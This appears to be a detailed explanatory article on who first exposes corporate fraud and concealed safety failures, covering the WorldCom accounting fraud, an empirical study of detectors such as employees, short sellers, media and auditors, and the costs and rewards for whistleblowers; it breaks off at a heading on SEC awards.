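# Who exposed hidden corporate fraud and safety failures: whistleblowers, journalists, short sellers or regulators

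## How a concealed failure comes to light

Companies have published false accounts, and sold products they knew to be dangerous, for years before anyone outside found out. Sometimes an employee reported the failure, a journalist or investor worked it out, an inspector found it, or an accident made it impossible to hide. A *discovery channel* is a type of person, body or event through which a hidden failure becomes known. The *first detector* is the person or body whose act began the chain of events that made the failure public, even if someone else later gets the credit. Which channels work for which kinds of failure matters to legislators deciding whom to protect or reward for speaking up and, more recently, to people asking how anyone would discover a flaw inside an AI system.

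### Fraud, concealed dangers and unnoticed defects

Fraud here means an intentional, material false statement. A statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's or customer's decision. The same wrong figure can be fraud or error, depending on intent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2401*, auditors look for intentional misstatements but do not decide whether anyone committed fraud in the legal sense.

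A concealed safety failure is a danger that people inside a company know about and keep from users or the authorities. If a manufacturer's tests show that a part can break and it keeps selling the part without telling anyone, it has concealed a danger, even if its accounts are accurate. A company can also both conceal a danger and report false numbers, as the blood-testing firm Theranos did.

Leaks, confessions and whistleblowers cannot expose a defect that nobody has noticed, because they depend on someone with inside knowledge of it. Somebody has to find the defect by testing the product, or users find it when the product fails. The developer of an AI model may know about a flaw and stay silent, or may not know that it exists.

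### The four steps

A concealed failure comes to light only when someone has access to evidence, recognises what it means, has a motive to disclose it, and is believed by someone able to act. Different people can meet these four conditions. For example, a clerk may give a reporter a document that the reporter understands but the clerk does not.

Each channel is strong at some of these steps and weak at others. Employees usually have the best access, and those who handle the figures or the product every day can often tell that something is wrong, but they risk their jobs by speaking up. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have a strong incentive to publicise bad news, but that incentive may make it hard for them to convince anyone, and they work from outside the company. Journalists have an audience but normally need an insider to give them documents. Regulators can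 demand records and act on them, provided they know which records to demand. An accident can expose a failure without anyone choosing to report it, because wreckage or an injured patient is visible evidence, but investigators must still work out the cause, and by then the harm has happened.

### Regulators, audits, lawsuits and short sales

A securities regulator, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States, protects investors by policing what companies tell them. An industry regulator supervises a product or sector, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The SEC oversees what a drug maker tells investors about its sales but leaves testing the drug's safety to the FDA. Their responsibilities overlap when a company misleads its shareholders about the safety of its products.

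In an audit, an independent accountant examines a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Management remains responsible for the statements. The auditor's duty covers misstatements from fraud as well as error, but the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) requires only "reasonable assurance", which it defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Large companies also employ internal auditors, who check the company's operations and controls. Both kinds of auditor can take a problem to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts on the board's behalf.

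When a company finds errors in its published accounts, it issues a formal correction called a restatement. Many restatements correct honest mistakes, so a restatement alone does not prove fraud.

In a securities class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought a company's securities during a stated period and lost money because of alleged false statements. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that investors filed 121 such suits in that half-year. These suits often follow a sharp fall in the share price, in which case they result from exposure rather than cause it.

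Suppose a short seller believes that a company whose shares trade at $50 has invented its profits. She borrows 1,000 shares and sells them for $50,000. If the fraud comes out and the price falls to $20, she buys 1,000 shares for $20,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $30,000, less the fee for the loan. If the price rises to $90 instead, she must spend $90,000 to replace the shares, and she loses $40,000 plus the fee. Her possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Even if she is right about the fraud, she can go broke before it is exposed.

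### WorldCom in 2002

At WorldCom, a telephone and data carrier based in Clinton, Mississippi, each of the four steps failed at least once before all of them succeeded together. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, reconstructed the events for the company's board, which they had joined only after the scandal broke. Their account has gaps because they could not interview chief executive Bernard Ebbers, finance chief Scott Sullivan or controller David Myers, and the outside auditor's staff refused to speak to them.

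WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, including what it paid to use other companies' lines. Accounting rules required it to deduct these costs from profit immediately. In 1999 and 2000 managers had made them look smaller by drawing down reserves for unpaid bills. When the reserves ran low, Sullivan had staff record part of the costs as assets, as though the company had bought equipment. A company deducts the price of an asset from profit gradually, over the years it uses the asset. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* explains that the change would have spread current expenses over perhaps ten years or longer. In the second quarter of 2001 staff recorded $560 million of line costs as assets, and WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million.

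Many employees saw this happen. The entries passed through several accounting groups, and by that quarter people in them were voicing concerns to one another. Myers once passed on the amount for the quarter, $742 million, on a Post-it Note. An employee who tracked capital spending refused twice to allocate the false sums among the company's businesses. A colleague did it instead, the second time because he feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. The director of general accounting e-mailed Myers "Where do I sign my confession?" after receiving an internal report that left out the latest false entry. These people had access to the entries and recognised what they were. But they had no reason to speak that outweighed the risk to their jobs, and they could not see whom to tell, since staff understood that the internal audit department reported to Sullivan. As far as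 Beresford and colleagues could learn, nobody took a concern about irregular accounting to that department before April 2002.

WorldCom staff repeatedly refused to give the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, access to the computerised general ledger, the master record of entries, and altered some documents before handing them over. Andersen did not report these obstacles to the audit committee. It also received at least one warning, in 2000, when WorldCom employees in Britain told its British team that American managers had instructed them to release $33.6 million from reserves that the employees already thought too small. The British team passed this on to Andersen's American team, which had the standing to act but apparently accepted management's explanation.

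Internal Audit also missed a chance. In December 2001 it received a chart that put $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the company's total for nine months, under the heading "Corporate". One auditor asked what projects the figure covered, but the department left most of the sum out of its final report and stated in a footnote that the figure excluded line costs. The auditors were studying how the company spent money in the field, not checking whether its financial statements were true, and they did not see what the number meant.

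Ebbers resigned in April 2002. At the end of May Cynthia Cooper, the vice president in charge of internal audit, brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending and widened it to include some of the accounting. Her reasons for acting then are still not settled. Some colleagues pointed to an article about a former employee's complaints. A manager whose own group had handled the false entries had sent it to her department, but Cooper denied that the article's specific allegations prompted her decision. Beresford and colleagues also mention an SEC letter of inquiry from March and Sullivan's screaming fit during another audit.

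On 29 May an employee who was asked why two sets of spending figures differed used the term "prepaid capacity", which the auditors had apparently never heard. Myers then e-mailed Cooper to suggest that there was little worth auditing, and Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter. This probably made things worse for them, since Cooper later told the magazine CFO that the finance executives' odd reactions were part of what turned her curiosity into suspicion. Her team worked at night and ran so many searches that the accounting system began to crash. Gene Morse, one of her managers, found the first false entry quickly once he could get into the system, because the sums were huge and round. An operations director had found the same kind of entry within minutes of getting full access that May, but he did not know that the treatment was improper. The fraud was easy to see, but only for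 someone who had access to the system and could recognise an improper entry.

On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office up the accounting hierarchy until they reached Myers, who admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. The board still took another week to act. Cooper had already told a director, Max Bobbitt, and the partner in charge at KPMG, the firm that had just replaced Andersen. She recalled that the external audit partner "wasn't initially concerned", whereas the board's investigators found that both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more information. When the audit committee met on 20 June, some of those without accounting training found Sullivan's defence reasonable, and he had until Monday 24 June to put it in writing. That day KPMG rejected the defence and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts.

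The next day, WorldCom (2002) announced improper transfers of $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797 million for the first quarter of 2002, or $3.852 billion in all. That figure covered only the line costs that the auditors had been investigating. By March 2003 Beresford and colleagues had identified $9.25 billion of improper entries going back to 1999, of which $7.3 billion concerned line costs and nearly $1 billion concerned revenue. CBS News' *Ebbers Sentenced To 25 Years* gave a figure of $11 billion. The company was trading as MCI by the time it completed its restatement, and MCI (2004) cut its pre-tax income for 2000 and 2001 by $74.4 billion. Most of that reduction, $59.8 billion, came from writing down goodwill and other assets that were no longer worth their recorded value, so the total does not measure the size of the false entries.

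### Detecting, accusing, confirming and punishing

To "expose" a fraud can mean to detect it, accuse the company in public, confirm the accusation, or punish those responsible. At WorldCom, Internal Audit detected the fraud, KPMG confirmed that the accounting was wrong, and the company itself then made the facts public. The SEC filed its first complaint the day after the announcement, alleging a fraud of more than $3.8 billion (SEC, 2002).

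Punishing the fraud took years and involved people who had played no part in discovering it. A federal judge approved a civil penalty that the SEC (2003) said was 75 times larger than any before it. A jury convicted Ebbers in March 2005, and he received a 25-year sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Bernard Ebbers* (2019). The SEC also sued four former employees, including two accountants from the group that had booked the false entries, one of whom had balked at the last of those entries.

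A class action recovered about $6 billion for some 834,000 WorldCom investors, according to The New York Sun's *Judge Approves Return of $6B to WorldCom Investors*. Their lawyers relied on evidence that others had already obtained. *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, by the investors' law firm BLB&G, describes how the judge made an exception to the usual bar on early document requests and ordered WorldCom to hand over about a million pages it had already given to Congress, the SEC and a grand jury. A separate group of shareholders accused executives of failing to write off more than $500 million in uncollectible bills while the company was pursuing a merger with Sprint. FindLaw's *How Misinterpretation of an Important Federal Securities Fraud Statute* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, even though it conceded that the officers had both motive and opportunity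 on the facts alleged.

The WorldCom fraud was found by the company's internal auditors, whose department reported for most purposes to the man who had ordered the false accounting entries. Dating the discovery by the first official charge would credit the SEC instead. The agency does deserve some credit, because it had asked WorldCom for data on its financial reporting in March 2002, and that request may have helped prompt the audit.

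## Counting who detected corporate fraud first

WorldCom's internal auditors found the fraud there, but one case doesn't show how often each type of detector comes first. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined the large US companies that shareholders had accused of fraud between 1996 and 2004 and identified who detected each case first. No single type of detector dominated. Employees, journalists and industry regulators, who seldom appeared in academic discussions of corporate governance, together exposed more than twice as many cases as auditors, the SEC and plaintiffs' lawyers combined.

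### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 cases

Dyck and colleagues started from a Stanford database of securities class actions. Such suits follow a fall in the share price so routinely that a fraud large enough to matter to investors is unlikely to come to light without prompting one. But many of these suits have little merit, so most of the work was excluding cases from the sample.

The database held 2,171 suits for the period. Restricting it to US companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501. Dyck and colleagues then dropped suits that judges had dismissed and suits that settled for less than $3 million, the level earlier research had used to separate frivolous suits from serious ones. They also dropped several groups of cases that did not allege wrongdoing by management, such as suits over biased research by stock analysts. That left 230. They read these cases and removed 14 in which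 executives had made an optimistic forecast and could not have known it would fail. The sample also covers only alleged frauds that ended after a 1995 law made weak suits harder to bring.

All of the 216 remaining cases are alleged frauds. The insurance that pays for settlements does not cover managers whom a court finds guilty of fraud, so companies settle before a verdict, almost always without admitting anything. The settlements therefore do not show whether the managers meant to deceive, although criminal courts did convict some of them, including two members of the family that controlled the cable company Adelphia. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) report in *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”* that 43% of the cases involved no restatement. In one of these, shareholders accused the drugstore chain CVS of promoting its expansion without disclosing that a shortage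 of pharmacists was forcing it to scale back. In another case, the credit for detecting the alleged fraud goes to Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers who warned in 2001 that Amazon might run out of money. Amazon later settled for $27.5 million, but Suria had made a pessimistic forecast, which is different from catching a company in a lie.

### Tracing each case to its first detector

For each case, the researchers searched a news archive for the period from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement, which produced about 800 articles. A law student and at least one of the three economists coded the case separately, and all three economists discussed any case that required judgement. A year later they divided the cases among themselves and coded them again without looking at the earlier results. They also sent a 70-page file of their evidence to other academics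 and asked for corrections.

The researchers also checked their findings against share prices. On average, a company's shares fell by 20% in the two days around the moment when, by their account, someone had blown the whistle. This is good evidence that they had the right date but weaker evidence that they had the right person, because the price would have fallen just as far whoever had supplied the news.

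The researchers credited whoever detected each fraud first. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the company's whistleblower. They credited the press only when a story gave no source for its information, not even an anonymous one.

Short sellers needed a rule of their own. They have good reasons to hide their part in an exposure, since companies may sue them or stop talking to them. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked at short interest, the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short. If its average over the three months before exposure was more than three standard deviations above its level in the year before, they took the case away from whoever had it and gave it to short sellers. (A standard deviation measures how much a figure normally fluctuates, so a jump of three is very unusual.)

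In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually during a financial crisis or after a change of managers. The researchers excluded these cases because nobody can count the frauds that boards stop before the public hears of them. The table shows who exposed the other 152, with the counts before the short-seller rule for comparison.

| First detector | Cases before the short-seller rule | Cases after it | Share of 152 cases | Share weighted by size |
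|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 5 | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 24 | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 22 | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 9 | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
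| Law firms | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Total | 142 | 152 | 100% | 100% |

Banks and stock exchanges do not appear at all. The last column weights each case by the settlements and fines that followed, with the largest tenth capped so that Enron ($7.4 billion) and the travel and property group Cendant ($9.7 billion) do not dominate the results. Only the media's share changes much. The median case exposed by journalists cost the companies and their advisers $145.5 million, compared with $34 million for all externally detected cases. Reporters win attention with scandals at famous companies, and they seem to leave the smaller and more technical ones alone.

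### How far the ranking depends on the coding

Employees rank first, but only six cases ahead of the media and industry regulators. The short-seller rule alone moved 17 cases to short sellers, ten of them from the company itself, three from analysts, two from the media and two from clients or competitors. Without the rule, short sellers would share last place with shareholders and law firms.

The modem maker 3Com is an example. In October 1997 Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, went through its quarterly report and noticed that revenue at US Robotics, which 3Com had just bought, had dropped from around $200 million a month to about $7 million just before the merger closed. The New York Times credited him with calling attention to the filing, but the case was counted as detected by short sellers because short interest had jumped beforehand. Someone had evidently bet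 against 3Com before Greenberg's column, but betting against a company doesn't inform the public. In terms of the four steps, the short interest shows that investors recognised a problem and had a motive to disclose it. We can only guess whether any of them did so, to Greenberg or to anyone else. The rule gives a reasonable upper limit on the short sellers' role, and five cases is the lower limit.

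The count may also understate the role of employees, because a journalist who cites no source may still have had one, most likely an employee. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They had clear evidence in 13 of the 20 media cases that the reporter had made the discovery directly. If employees had tipped off the reporters in the other seven, the employees' share would rise from 17% to 22%. If they had tipped off the reporters in all 20, it would rise to 30%.

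Several people often contributed in turn, so the label depends on where the coder decides the chain began. At Accredo Health, a specialist pharmacy company, the credit goes to the auditor, Ernst & Young, which concluded in 2003 that customers would never pay $53.3 million of the bills the company had taken over in an acquisition. Accredo's own accountants had found this out earlier that year, but the company had kept quiet. For America West Airlines, the credit goes instead to the earlier source, its employees. Maintenance workers sent an unusual number of complaints to the Federal Aviation Administration's safety hotline during a labour dispute, and the agency then made the problem public by putting the airline on a watch list. Both codings are defensible, but a stricter or looser definition of "first" would change either one. WorldCom's internal auditors were employees who reported to management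 and a board that then announced the fraud, so a case like theirs could be coded under "employees" or under the company itself.

The economists labeled the 112 of the 152 cases they were most confident in "smoking guns", and the distribution among these is nearly the same as in the full set. The label does not always mean that the evidence is direct. For example, they gave it to the America Online case, in which they credited the auditor with pushing the company into a $385 million accounting charge in 1996. The newspaper passage they quote as support reports that the finance chief, when asked whether the accountant had pushed, called the question "not relevant".

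These percentages are shares of the frauds that came out, so even with perfect coding they would not measure how reliable each channel is. Frauds that nobody caught could have a different pattern. A large share also doesn't mean that people in that group usually speak up. If five employees knew about each of the 152 frauds, which is probably too few, then 760 people could have reported something, but an employee did so first in only 26 cases. Employees top the table because so many of them are in a position to know, even though most don't report it.

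### Testing three theories of who should catch fraud

Lawyers and economists had three main theories about who ought to expose fraud. In the legal view, this is the job of auditors and the SEC, because they have a mandate to do it. In the private litigation view, it falls to plaintiffs' lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look for cases because they earn a share of any settlement. In the third view, it falls to shareholders and lenders, who have money at risk, and to the auditors and analysts who work on their behalf.

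In the raw counts, auditors and the SEC together found only 26 cases, and law firms found only five. Shareholders, auditors and analysts together found 42, or 28%. Adding short sellers raises that to only 64.

Dyck and colleagues tested the theories formally with a conditional logit, a statistical model of a choice among several candidates. Each case has ten candidates, one for each row of the table. The model gives each candidate *j* a score *s(j)*, based on traits such as whether it can earn a reward, and the probability that *j* is the detector is exp(*s(j)*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all ten. A theory does well if the candidates it favors are detectors more often than the others. The legal and litigation theories did badly. Other things being equal, the people they favor were less likely than others to expose a fraud, the opposite of what the theories predict. Having money at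 risk made no measurable difference.

Three other traits did matter: a direct monetary reward, career incentives and inside access. The first estimate below is for the monetary reward, which the researchers counted as available to short sellers and to employees in health care, where whistleblowers can claim part of what the government recovers. They counted analysts, auditors, regulators, law firms, journalists and the SEC as having career incentives, and auditors and employees as having inside access.

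| Trait of the candidate | Coefficient | Effect reported by Dyck and colleagues | Chance for one candidate in ten, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary reward | 0.949 | +23 percentage points | 22% |
| Career incentive | 0.464 | +11.5 points | 15% |
| No inside access | −0.596 | −15 points | 6% |

The last column applies the model's formula to ten otherwise equal candidates and gives much smaller effects than the reported figures. Those figures are about a quarter of the coefficients, which is what the formula yields for a candidate whose chance is already close to one half, but few candidates start near that when there are ten. The effects have the same direction in both calculations, and a reward still more than doubles a candidate's chance.

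When the cases are weighted by size, the effect of access to information is no longer statistically significant. Dyck and colleagues infer that the difficulty of gathering information keeps ordinary frauds hidden but not the largest ones, which are worth investigating for outsiders too.

The test's strongest evidence relies heavily on the short-interest rule. Of the 29 cases credited to short sellers and health care employees, 17 are included only because of that rule. The results hold up when the researchers use only their smoking-gun cases, but this doesn't fully remove the problem, because those include at least six of the recoded short-seller cases. A simpler comparison better supports the effect of money. Employees exposed seven of the 17 frauds in health care but only 19 of the 135 in other industries.

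### What auditors, analysts and journalists gained

To test whether detectors had a career incentive to expose fraud, Dyck and colleagues tracked what happened to them afterwards. Of the 16 auditors who exposed a client, eight lost the account around the time the fraud came out. By comparison, large companies in general changed auditor in about 5% of years, and companies whose fraud was exposed from outside did so in about 15% of cases. The client almost always initiated the change. Exposing a fraud also brought auditors no significant increase in new clients.

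Analysts, at least, do not seem to have harmed their careers by exposing fraud. Half of those who exposed one were already on Institutional Investor magazine's list of top analysts, compared with about 10% of their colleagues covering the same companies. Perhaps only analysts with an established reputation could risk accusing a company, or perhaps nobody listened to the others. Analysts who exposed a fraud were no more likely than their colleagues to be promoted afterwards. After adjustment for experience, they were less likely to lose their place on the list within two years, but that estimate is based on 34 analysts.

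Journalists who exposed fraud did somewhat better. Three of the 17 with traceable careers (18%) had a better job within a year and none had a worse one, while 10% of comparable reporters moved up and 12% moved down. The group is so small that one promotion more or less would shift the 18% by about 6 percentage points. Employees fared worst, often losing their jobs.

### Changes after Enron

Enron's collapse in late 2001 and WorldCom's in 2002 led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act barred audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, and increased the SEC's budget. A new auditing standard on fraud followed in October.

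Before the act, auditors exposed seven of 114 cases, or 6%. Afterwards they exposed nine of 38, or 24%. This is the only large shift that is statistically significant. The SEC went from six cases to four, but its share rose from 5% to about 10% because the later period was shorter and had fewer cases overall. With two fewer cases, its share would not have risen, though Dyck and colleagues call the increase a surge. Employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the act gave them new protection against dismissal. When every case counts equally, the media's share falls from 15% to 8% in the paper's table, although the text describes a larger role for the media.

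It is harder to say why auditors became more active, because the reforms and the collapse of Arthur Andersen came within months of one another. Andersen's failure as Enron's auditor made its rivals more afraid of liability. Its collapse also sent more than 350 large companies to new auditors, who have less to lose by rejecting figures that their predecessor approved, as KPMG did at WorldCom. The later group also leaves out frauds that came to light only after the sample closed in 2004. If auditors find fraud sooner than other detectors do, their share would have shrunk as more cases came to light.

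### Why fraud examiners get a different answer

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, found that 43% of cases began with a tip, a figure often cited in discussions of how fraud comes to light. Internal audit came next with 15% of cases, followed by management review with 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. This suggests that tips from employees exposed about 24% of the frauds (55% of 43%), not very far from the 17% that Dyck and colleagues found.

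The resemblance is mostly a coincidence, because the two studies count different things. The survey covers "occupational" fraud, which people commit against the organisation they work for. Of its 2,402 cases, 90% involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, such as padded expense claims and payments on fake invoices. Only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, and only a quarter of the victims were public companies.

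In a typical case, then, the employer is the victim and wants to know about the fraud. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing can go to a supervisor, and 32% of those who bypassed the formal reporting channels did so. At WorldCom the people at the top had ordered the fraud, so telling a supervisor would have achieved little. The survey also covers how the organisation found out, whereas Dyck and colleagues studied how the public did. The victims alerted the media in just 1% of cases.

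ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it accepted only completed investigations with an identified culprit. Most of the examiners, 59%, work in-house for a single employer, so the sample is bound to include many frauds that reached an internal investigator. The "tip" category also describes how information arrived, not who discovered the fraud. The same employee's discovery would count as a tip if she reported it and as internal audit if she worked in that department. The survey is a useful guide for a company worried about theft by its staff, but it provides little evidence about who exposes fraud by the company itself.

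### Smaller companies and China

The results for large American companies may not carry over to others. The median company in the sample had a market value of about $3.5 billion, and companies of that size attract analysts, reporters and short sellers. Other researchers studied much smaller companies, with median values of $214 million and $262 million. Dyck and colleagues report in their appendix that the company itself was the source in 49 to 58% of restatements and 71% of a set of SEC enforcement cases in those studies, compared with 32% of cases in their own sample. Outsiders probably watch small companies less closely. But the press also writes less about them, which makes it harder to discover that an employee or a regulator had forced the company to come forward.

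Sun, Sun and Wu (2021), in *Who detects corporate fraud under the thriving of the new media?*, asked the same question about companies listed in China, using frauds from 2006 to 2015. They found the media to be the most important external market mechanism for exposing fraud to the public. Analysts and short sellers rarely exposed a fraud themselves, but companies with abnormal short selling were more likely to have a fraud exposed. Dyck and colleagues would have credited short sellers with many such cases, while Sun and colleagues treat the selling as a sign that a fraud will soon be exposed. This difference alone may explain part of the short sellers' larger role in the American count.

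## Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees top the American count mainly because they come across evidence in the course of their ordinary work, whereas an analyst or short seller has to search for it in financial reports and industry trends. Dyck and colleagues take this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. An employee may gain much less than a short seller from exposing a fraud, but often learns of it without extra effort or expense.

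George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, encountered misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. At Cendant, accounting staff who were integrating a newly acquired business revealed the fraud.

Few frauds can go on without several employees knowing about them and often helping. Some of these employees share in the proceeds, but most don't. A *whistleblower* is someone with inside knowledge of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person able to act on it. WorldCom's accounting staff voiced their concerns to one another for months, but that did not make them whistleblowers by this definition.

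### Where reports stop

The nearest person an employee can tell is a supervisor, but the report goes no further if the supervisor ordered the wrongdoing or answers to someone who did. In a 2014 survey, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing, according to an article from NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems to employers.

A hotline, a telephone line or website for staff reports, lets employees report wrongdoing without going through a supervisor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting or auditing. In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to the anti-corruption centre U4. But a company can have a hotline that nobody uses. The NAVEX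 article describes executive teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling staff the hotline exists.

The largest study of hotlines suggests that this goal is a mistake. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose customers include over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high number of reports as evidence that management is trying to deal with problems before they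 end up in court.

This is a correlation. The companies that used their hotlines most were also older and more profitable, so good management may have produced both the reports and the clean legal record. The reports cover harassment and theft as well as financial manipulation. A hotline that helps catch a warehouse manager who steals may do little to expose a finance chief who invents profits, since the people who run the hotline may work for him.

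Employees can next go to the board. WorldCom's directors took a week to act after the head of internal audit brought them the evidence. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telephone company ICG, had leverage that few employees have. He resigned within months of taking the job and forced the company to reveal its misconduct as he left.

An employee can write to a regulator, as someone did to the SEC about Symbol Technologies, a maker of bar-code scanners. The agency receives far more tips than it can turn into cases. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025. In the following year the SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions, of which 235 were standalone cases and the rest followed from earlier convictions, injunctions and similar orders. Many tips presumably describe nothing illegal, but a good one can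 get lost among them, especially if it is anonymous, because investigators may have no way to ask the writer for more information.

Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, first tried to profit by selling the company's shares short, but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider trading rules. He then gave information to a short seller, who did not pay him, and to a lawyer for shareholders, who gave him only a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay for his story, and the government would not hire him as a consultant. Dyck and colleagues credit him with exposing Dynegy's fraud. He could not find another job, had to leave his home town, and suffered a break-in and threats.

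### What whistleblowers lose

Beatty lost more than most whistleblowers, but losses of this kind were common. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person had lost their job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly altered responsibilities. Many other employees withheld their names. The economists put the unnamed share at 45% in their introduction but at 37% later on. The second figure matches their list of cases, in which ten of 27 are unnamed.

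The 82% comes from only 17 cases, and that figure matches the list only if Donald McLendon is counted three times. McLendon was an executive who exposed billing fraud at the hospital chain Columbia/HCA and the home-care company Olsten. Counting him once gives 12 out of 15, or 80%, so the error barely changes the result.

A bigger problem is which cases the figure counts as job losses. It includes Vogel, although he resigned and was running another company within a year. It also includes Weston Smith, an executive at the hospital company HealthSouth, who was sentenced to 27 months in prison for his part in the fraud, not for reporting it. But the list counts William Kerley, finance chief of the property company JDN Realty, as having kept his position, even though he won $2.3 million in a suit for wrongful dismissal. The figure also lacks a comparison group. People lose their jobs at companies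 that collapse in scandal whether or not they spoke up, and the researchers did not measure how many of the whistleblowers' silent colleagues lost theirs.

Even so, the individual histories strongly suggest that reporting harmed employees. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved between five towns in the next ten years. A lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, said that Bingham would never work in corporate America again. Galatis appeared on the cover of Time magazine, but his co-workers shunned him and he later said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." Employees who stayed silent probably expected to lose more or gain less than those who decided that speaking up was worth the risk.

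Legal protection has not obviously changed this. Employees exposed a smaller share of frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened the rules against dismissing whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little benefit when coworkers turn hostile and promotions stop, and none if the exposure bankrupts the employer. More recent evidence is thinner and comes partly from government. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pressed the Department of Homeland Security to resolve retaliation complaints on time. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* names demotion and firing among the risks that federal whistleblowers face. The SEC says some members of a group that shared an award of about $12 million in October 2024 had suffered hardship because they reported.

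### Qui tam rewards in health care

Some American employees can earn a great deal by reporting fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can bring a *qui tam* suit, which is a suit on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. For example, someone could sue if they know that a hospital is billing Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, for treatment it never gave. WorldCom's accountants could not have brought such a suit over the company's false accounts, because the victims were investors.

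Dyck and colleagues report that successful qui tam whistleblowers collected $46.7 million on average. The average covers three awards, one of $70 million to Alderson and two of $35 million. Both smaller awards appear beside McLendon's name, so he may have received two or the list may repeat one. The suits took five to ten years, and others failed. The government did not join branch manager Mark Parker's suit against Apria Healthcare, and he won nothing.

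Such rewards may explain why employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% elsewhere. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 200 samples.

But health care might differ in other ways. Earlier research had found more whistleblowing in sensitive industries such as oil and banking, perhaps because their staff feel a stronger moral duty. Health care companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what the executives are doing. Dyck and colleagues therefore used a logit model to estimate the odds that an employee exposes a given fraud, controlling for regulated industries and for the typical number of management layers in each industry.

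In health care, employees exposed 7 cases and others exposed 10, so the odds that an employee exposed a case were 7 to 10. Elsewhere they were 19 to 116. The odds were therefore about 4.3 times as high in health care. The table shows how that ratio changes depending on the controls used.

| Controls | Health care coefficient | Odds ratio | Added probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.452 | 4.3 | 27 points |
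| Regulated industry | 1.577 | 4.8 | 30 points |
| Depth of hierarchy | 1.646 | 5.2 | 31 points |
| Both | 1.950 | 7.0 | 37 points |

The odds ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. Employees exposed fewer frauds in industries with deeper hierarchies, but neither control explains the health care effect, and the estimate grows when both are included. The estimate is still very imprecise. Even without controls, the 95% range for the odds ratio is roughly 1.5 to 13.

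The individual cases give some support to the idea that money explains why employees exposed a larger share of fraud in health care. Seven companies on the list of employee cases are recognisably in health care, and four of them (Apria, Columbia/HCA, Olsten and Quorum) faced a qui tam suit. Without those four, employees exposed three of the remaining 13 health care frauds, or 23%. With so few cases, that is not clearly different from the 14% in other industries. Smith came forward at HealthSouth to limit his legal liability, and doctors at the clinic company PhyCor wanted better working conditions. We can't tell how many of the people who sued would have spoken up without a reward.

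The comparison could also understate the effect of rewards, because the study counts defence contractors among the other industries. They sell to the government too, so their employees can bring qui tam suits. But the comparison could overstate the effect if nurses and billing clerks recognise fraud more easily than, say, staff at a software company, which controls for regulation or hierarchy cannot rule out. A clerk who sees both the treatment record and the bill does not need to know accounting rules to recognise fraud.

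### Awards from the SEC

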